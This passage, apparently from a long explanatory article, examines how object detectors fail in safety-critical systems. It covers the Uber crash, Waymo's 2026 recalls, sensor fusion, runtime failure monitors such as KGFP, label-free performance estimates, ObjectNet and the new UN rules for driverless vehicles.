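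After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake even when braking can only make a collision less severe. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That suggests the fault was fixable, but it is weak evidence about how the new software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because Uber's engineers already knew the details of this case.

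The crash provides little evidence about camera-based detectors like those ranked on COCO, since the labels came from radar and lidar. But it shows how much damage an unstable label can do when other software depends on it. Detectors also change their labels when little has changed in the scene, as Rosenfeld and colleagues found when they moved an image of an elephant around a photograph of a living room.

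### Closed lanes and police signals

More recent incidents are harder to analyse, because public accounts describe what a car did but rarely what its software computed. The clearest examples involve Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. In June 2026, it recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

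In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* summarises the department's reasons. Three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic.

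Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, though The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871. One recall is for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other is for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes and notes that the filing contains no final fix. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. The closed-lane recall was Waymo's second over freeway closures within five months, which suggests that the first did not cover every case.

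A car could enter a closed lane for at least three reasons. Its detector might miss the cones and signs, which would be a failure of perception. The detector might find them, but the software might not infer that together they mark the lane as closed. Or the software might correctly classify the lane as closed and still plan a path into it, which would be a failure of planning. The public descriptions of the closed-lane cases do not establish which happened.

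The other incidents seem to involve interpretation and planning more than detection. A car that tries to get around a patrol car presumably detected it but may have treated it as a slow vehicle to overtake. A car that fails to stay stopped at a hand signal must have stopped first, so it probably misread the officer's gestures or decided too early that it could go. These inferences rest on brief accounts, and technical data could overturn them.

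Better detection scores might not prevent such incidents. COCO has no category for traffic cones, and even a detector that found every cone would only output a list of boxes. Other software would have to infer from these that the lane was closed.

These failures need to be weighed against Waymo's overall safety record. In analyses covering at least tens of millions of driverless miles, Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

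The difference is large, and the distance is long enough for injury crashes to be a meaningful measure. But the result comes from the company itself and depends on how well the human comparison matches the roads and conditions its cars drove in. It also counts only crashes that caused injuries, so it excludes cases where a car drove into a closed lane and endangered road workers without hitting anyone. The cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle a rare situation badly.

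### Why a system can be safer than its detector

Waymo's crash figures measure the performance of the whole vehicle, which can compensate for many of its detector's errors by using several sensors, combining observations over time and driving cautiously when uncertainty is high.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 5 percent of obstacles and each report an obstacle in 1 percent of empty scenes. If their errors are independent, the results are:

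| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | 5% | 1% |
| React if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| React only if both report one | 9.75% | 0.01% |

Reacting to either sensor nearly eliminates misses but doubles the false alarms, and requiring both to detect an obstacle has the opposite effect. Real errors are only partly independent. Darkness affects a camera more than lidar, which supplies its own light, but a small or partly hidden object can be hard for both to detect. If lidar also missed a fifth of the obstacles that the camera missed, a system that reacted to either sensor would miss 1 percent of obstacles, four times as many as the table shows.

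Uber's test car had one lidar unit, eight radars and at least ten cameras. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the car's software prioritized some tracking methods over others and also considered how recent each observation was. Radar estimated Herzberg's speed when it first detected her. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, its data replaced the radar data instead of adding to it, and the software treated her as a new object whose speed it could not determine.

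Tracking an object over time can correct brief errors. For example, a detector might find a pedestrian in 80 percent of frames and report a nonexistent one in 1 percent. If the system accepts a pedestrian only after detections in at least three of five frames, and errors in different frames are independent, it will find 94 percent of real pedestrians, and the false-alarm rate will fall to about one in 100,000. But tracking also adds a delay. At ten frames per second, five frames take half a second, in which a car at 45 miles per hour travels about 10 metres.

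Tracking objects across frames works best on intermittent errors, such as when an object disappears from the output after moving a few pixels. It helps much less when the cause of the error persists. Mütze and colleagues found that Grounding DINO repeatedly missed objects in particular areas of a street scene, and a pedestrian walking slowly through such an area could go undetected for many frames. A detector could likewise mistake a bag of crisps held at a constant angle for a gun in every frame.

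A cautious planner can reduce the harm when perception remains uncertain. It can slow the car for an object before the system has identified it as a person, a bicycle or something else. At Uber's braking limit, a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour but only 17 or 18 from 35, not counting the time the braking takes to build up. Slowing down early would have given the sensors and the operator more time. But too much caution can also be dangerous, because unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Uber introduced its one-second pause to avoid false alarms of this kind. Companies can also keep a system out of situations it handles poorly, as Waymo is doing by keeping its cars off freeways until it has a fix.

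People can provide redundancy too, but the rule for combining their judgements matters as much as it does for sensors. At Kenwood, three officials correctly cancelled the alert, but one person who had missed the cancellation could still set off an armed response. In effect, the school system reacted if any recipient thought the alert was real, so sending it to 15 people increased the risk of acting on a false alarm. The Lawyers' Committee recommends requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone can override a cancellation.

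## Tests and warnings beyond a fixed test set

A car can respond to a possible detection error by slowing down, and a security system by asking for a human check, but only if something warns of the error. When a detector misses a pedestrian, its output doesn't reveal the mistake, because it looks the same as for an empty road. Some researchers therefore build monitors, programs that run alongside a detector and warn when its output is probably unreliable. Others estimate a detector's performance on unlabelled images, or design tests that depend less on how one set of photographs was collected.

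### Predicting a missed person

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, describe a monitor called KGFP that predicts whether YOLOv8 has missed anyone in an image. It compares two descriptions of the image. One consists of the detector's own features at three scales. The other is a list of 768 numbers from DINO, a general-purpose network that learned from unlabelled images. Small trainable networks turn each description into a list of 64 numbers, a and b, and the monitor measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

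similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

The monitor accepts the image if the similarity is above a threshold and warns otherwise. Two random lists of this length almost always have a similarity close to 0, so Zimmermann and colleagues expect very strange inputs to trigger a warning by default.

To train the KGFP monitor, the researchers ran YOLOv8 on COCO's training photographs of people and marked an image as unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. KGFP therefore learns from actual failures, whereas filters for unfamiliar objects learn only what is normal. The researchers then set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5 percent of safe images.

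The table shows the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found, first in all images and then only in the images that each monitor accepted. KNN is a filter that rejects images whose features are far from those of the training images.

| Test images | All images | Accepted by KGFP | Accepted by KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3 | 84.5 | 65.1 |
| COCO-O: bad weather | 66.1 | 71.4 | 68.3 |
| COCO-O: handmade | 31.5 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
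| COCO-O: paintings | 29.7 | 36.2 | 32.8 |
| COCO-O: sketches | 24.9 | 29.5 | 32.7 |
| COCO-O: cartoons | 13.2 | 19.3 | 14.3 |
| COCO-O: tattoos | 9.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |

On COCO, KGFP cut the share of missed people in accepted images from 35.7 to 15.5 percent. KNN barely helped there, presumably because YOLOv8 misses many people in ordinary photographs. A monitor trained on the same labels with DINO's description alone reached only 69.1 percent, so the monitor also needs the detector's own features.

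The benefit was much smaller on COCO-O. The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for both ordinary images and new visual styles, but its results average 34.2 percent for the new styles. In the cartoons that KGFP accepted, YOLOv8 still missed four in five people.

A system would have to react more often than the 5 percent false-alarm rate suggests, because it must also respond to correct warnings. The COCO test photographs contain four people on average, and missing any one of them makes an image unsafe, so unsafe images are probably common. If half the images were unsafe and the monitor caught 70 percent of those, it would reject 37.5 percent of all images. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report the actual share of unsafe images. Some of the improvement may also come from rejecting crowded photographs, where a detector has the most people to miss. Every COCO test photograph contains at least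 one person, so the test doesn't measure how often the monitor would raise an alarm on an empty road.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) proposes three measures that would make such trade-offs easier to see. Safety gain is the share of dangerous images that a monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share of dangerous images it lets through, and availability cost is the share of safe images it rejects. In the hypothetical example above, these would be 70, 30 and 5 percent.

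KGFP has to run a second large network on each image, and its developers have not yet measured the delay this adds. They suggest checking only every few frames of a video. Combining several frames may also improve the warnings. *TRIM* (2026), a monitor for lidar-based detectors, distinguished failures better when it tracked the detector's internal activity over a sequence of frames than when it used one frame.

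### Measuring damage to the image

The image-quality warning that Becker and colleagues propose needs no examples of failure. They attach a small network to several layers of a detector's backbone and train it on photographs damaged by random combinations of blur, noise, compression and similar effects. The network learns to give similar outputs for two different photographs with the same damage, and different outputs for photographs with different damage. Its output therefore depends mainly on the damage and little on what the picture shows. Becker and colleagues call the resulting arrangement of outputs a degradation manifold. The warning score is the distance from the average output for clean photographs:

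score = 1 − similarity to the clean average

An operator sets the threshold using clean images, and may have to reset it for a new camera.

The version for YOLOv10 separated damaged COCO photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 88.6 percent at the mildest level of mixed corruptions and 97.1 percent at the most severe. The best warning based on a detector's confidence scores reached only 77.7 percent at the most severe level. A plain classifier, trained on the same features and damaged images to separate damaged from clean, scored 85.4 percent at the mildest level and 90.2 percent at the most severe, so most of the advantage over confidence scores comes simply from training on damaged images.

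Real weather was harder to recognise. In seven tests on heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog, AUROC ranged from 64.2 to 91.0 without simulated weather in training, and from 71.9 to 97.3 with it. For light snow, AUROC was 51.3 without simulated weather, which is almost chance, and 81.0 with it. The method also misses particular kinds of image damage. It could not tell darkened photographs from clean ones at the first four of five levels of darkening, but recognised them easily at the fifth.

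The score is only loosely related to detection errors. Becker and colleagues compared 24 kinds of image damage at five strengths. Damage that was easier to recognise generally lowered YOLOv10's mAP more, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but the linear correlation was only 0.41. A detector may also work well on a noisy image and still miss a half-hidden pedestrian in a sharp one. Becker and colleagues present the score as a sign that imaging conditions have changed, not as a prediction of failure.

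### When the detector and the monitor fail together

Both kinds of monitor use the detector's own features, so they might fail on the same images as the detector. What matters for safety is how often a miss occurs without a warning:

P(miss without warning) = P(miss) × P(no warning, given a miss)

Suppose a detector misses someone in 2 percent of clear images and the monitor catches 90 percent of those cases. A miss without a warning then occurs in 0.2 percent of clear images. If the detector misses someone in 40 percent of foggy images and the monitor catches half of those cases, a miss without a warning occurs in 20 percent of foggy images. A monitor's average performance is a poor measure of the protection it provides if the monitor gets worse in the same conditions as the detector.

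KGFP shows some of this pattern. Its AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images fell from 92.9 on COCO to 80.3 on COCO-O, where YOLOv8 also did far worse. The degradation score, by contrast, usually works best on heavily damaged images, which harm detection most.

A monitor that shares the detector's backbone can still be useful. Lee and colleagues found that a backbone's features contained evidence of an unfamiliar object, and that most of this evidence was gone in the classifier's layers. A monitor can use the evidence in the backbone. A second network such as DINO adds some independence, but it receives the same pixels, so it can't detect a person the camera failed to capture. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that an attacker could design an image to deceive both networks. The objection therefore holds for some inputs, and developers can find out which ones by measuring how many of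 the detector's failures go without a warning in each condition.

### Estimating performance without labels

A warning does not show how much worse a detector has become or which operating threshold would now suit it. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, try to estimate this from a single unlabelled image.

The researchers first ran a small YOLOv10 model on labelled COCO photographs of people, using clean images and images with 17 kinds of damage. They used the labels to calculate precision, recall and false positives per image at every threshold for each condition. They then trained a small network to predict these curves from the detector's features for one image. The prediction describes how the detector would perform on many images in the same condition, such as heavy blur, but doesn't show whether it is right about that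 particular image.

The predicted precision-recall curves were off by 0.054 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the average curve for every condition gave an error of 0.128. However, counting all types of curve, the predictions were less accurate than the average curve in 4 of the 18 conditions.

The next table shows what happened when the researchers used the predictions to choose a threshold. F1 is the average over the 18 conditions.

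| How the threshold was chosen | F1 | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean images | 0.641 | 0.148 |
| One lower threshold for all conditions | 0.654 | 0.285 |
| Predicted from each image | 0.660 | 0.327 |
| Best for each condition, using the test labels | 0.662 | 0.324 |

The predictions came close to the best possible result, but about two-thirds of the improvement could be had without a monitor, by lowering the fixed threshold. Overall, recall rose from 51.2 to 56.6 percent, while false positives more than doubled.

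A user who can't accept that may prefer the highest recall within a limit on false alarms. With a limit of 0.1 per image, the raw predictions led to too many false alarms in about 10 of the 18 conditions. After the researchers calibrated the method on labelled images, it stayed within the limit in all 18, though they caution that it may not do so under new conditions.

The method assumes that new images resemble conditions for which developers have already measured the curves, and they must repeat the measurements if they retrain the detector. A more detailed version still worked on 650 new combinations of two kinds of damage, with an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.211 for the average curve. On real driving photographs, grouped by scene and time of day, the error for vehicles fell from 0.068 to 0.031. But a version that received only the brightness of the image reached 0.037, so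 much of the improvement may come from telling day from night.

Other methods produce a single score for a whole batch of images. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, use the boxes that NMS normally deletes. If many confident boxes surround a confident detection, the detection is probably right. If a low-confidence detection closely matches the weaker boxes around it, the detector has probably settled on a place with no object. The researchers turn these two patterns into scores and estimate

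mAP = w₀ + w₁ × consistency + w₂ × reliability

where they fit the weights on labelled images with different kinds of damage. The typical error was 4.6 points for vehicles and 3.6 for pedestrians, compared with 6.9 and 6.0 for the best earlier methods. That is accurate enough to notice a collapse from 40 to 20, but not to choose between detectors a point apart. The method also needs adapting for detectors that run without NMS.

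In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) alter each image in several ways and measure how closely the detector's boxes overlap across the altered versions. In controlled comparisons of detectors, their score agreed with label-based measures more than 90 percent of the time. However, the score could still be high when a detector makes the same mistake consistently, as EfficientDet-D7 did when it kept labelling a shark as an airplane.

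### Photographs taken to order

Before deployment, developers can also look for weaknesses with better tests. People tend to share photographs of upright chairs in dining rooms, so a collection drawn from the web over-represents such scenes. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead paid people to photograph objects in their own homes according to random instructions. A phone app specified one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and showed an on-screen box to help people align the object. Nearly 6,000 workers took 95,824 photographs. The researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of household object, and rejected many of the others because the worker had photographed a picture on a screen.

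Six image classifiers trained on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, measured on the 113 categories that the two datasets share. ResNet-152 named 29 percent of the ObjectNet objects correctly, while people named about 95 percent in a preliminary test.

Random instructions should make it possible to measure each factor's effect. Barbu and colleagues report that the best and worst settings differ by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers ranked the settings separately within each category before averaging. With only about 40 photographs of each category per room, chance alone could produce a gap of 10 points or more. The ranking doesn't inflate the overall drop.

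Training on similar photographs helped less than usual. When the researchers retrained ResNet-152's last layer on eight ObjectNet images per category, accuracy rose by 10 points, compared with about 37 points on eleven other datasets in an earlier study. Even with 64 images per category, accuracy reached only 50 percent.

ObjectNet contains only objects that people can safely pick up and turn at home, so it has no cars or pedestrians. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) therefore describes it as less biased than other collections but not free of bias.

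### Choosing what to vary and what to report

ObjectNet varies several factors at once and separates their effects afterwards. Zlotnikov and colleagues instead moved or rotated one object within a photograph and left the rest unchanged. Their method identifies the cause of a failure more clearly, but it can miss harmful combinations, such as the unusual poses in unusual contexts that Zhao and colleagues tested.

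An easier check is to test a detector on photographs someone else collected for another purpose. D-FINE, for example, lost most of its lead over an older detector in such a test. The results need careful interpretation because two collections may define the same category differently.

Reporting results for the worst-performing group can reveal failures that an average hides, such as a pedestrian detector's high miss rate for children. But results for small groups are unreliable. If a detector's true miss rate is 5 percent, a sample of 100 people can easily give a result 4 percentage points too high or too low. When a test covers many groups, one will probably look bad by chance, so researchers should check that group's result on new images. They should also set the detection threshold before testing and report false alarms alongside misses, because lowering the threshold can reduce any group's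 miss rate while increasing false alarms.

### Will developers overfit the next benchmark too?

Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, told Axios that the ObjectNet results showed the field had spent "tons of our resources overfitting on ImageNet". If he is right, developers might just overfit to a new benchmark too.

As classifiers improved on ImageNet between 2012 and 2018, they also improved on ObjectNet, and the gap between the two scores stayed roughly the same. If the progress had been specific to ImageNet's test images, the ObjectNet scores should have stalled. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from ObjectNet's different kind of photograph. Overfitting more plausibly explains small leads at the top of a heavily used benchmark, such as D-FINE's on COCO.

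Barbu and colleagues took several precautions against models being fitted to ObjectNet. It has no training set, and its licence forbids using the images to adjust a model. Each image has a one-pixel red border, which helps people find copies that have leaked into training sets. Developers could still try many designs and keep the one with the best ObjectNet score, which would fit the design to the test without training on it. To counter this, the researchers propose replacing the images regularly, which their largely automatic collection system makes feasible.

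### Rules for driverless vehicles

Regulators face a similar problem if they approve vehicles based on a fixed test. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must use credible methods such as simulation, track tests and real-world tests, and that monitoring continues after deployment.

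In a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs also lists draft guidance that covers performance in normal, critical and failure situations. Under this approach, a detector's benchmark score would be at most one piece of evidence about the whole driving system. A manufacturer could strengthen its safety case with tests in fog, results on detecting children or measurements of how often a monitor misses failures.

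This makes it harder to pass by tuning a detector to one set of images, but much still depends on which evidence the manufacturer chooses and how well the regulator can challenge it. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in June 2026 as the start of a framework that will need refinement, but said they should not count as definitive validation of the technology.
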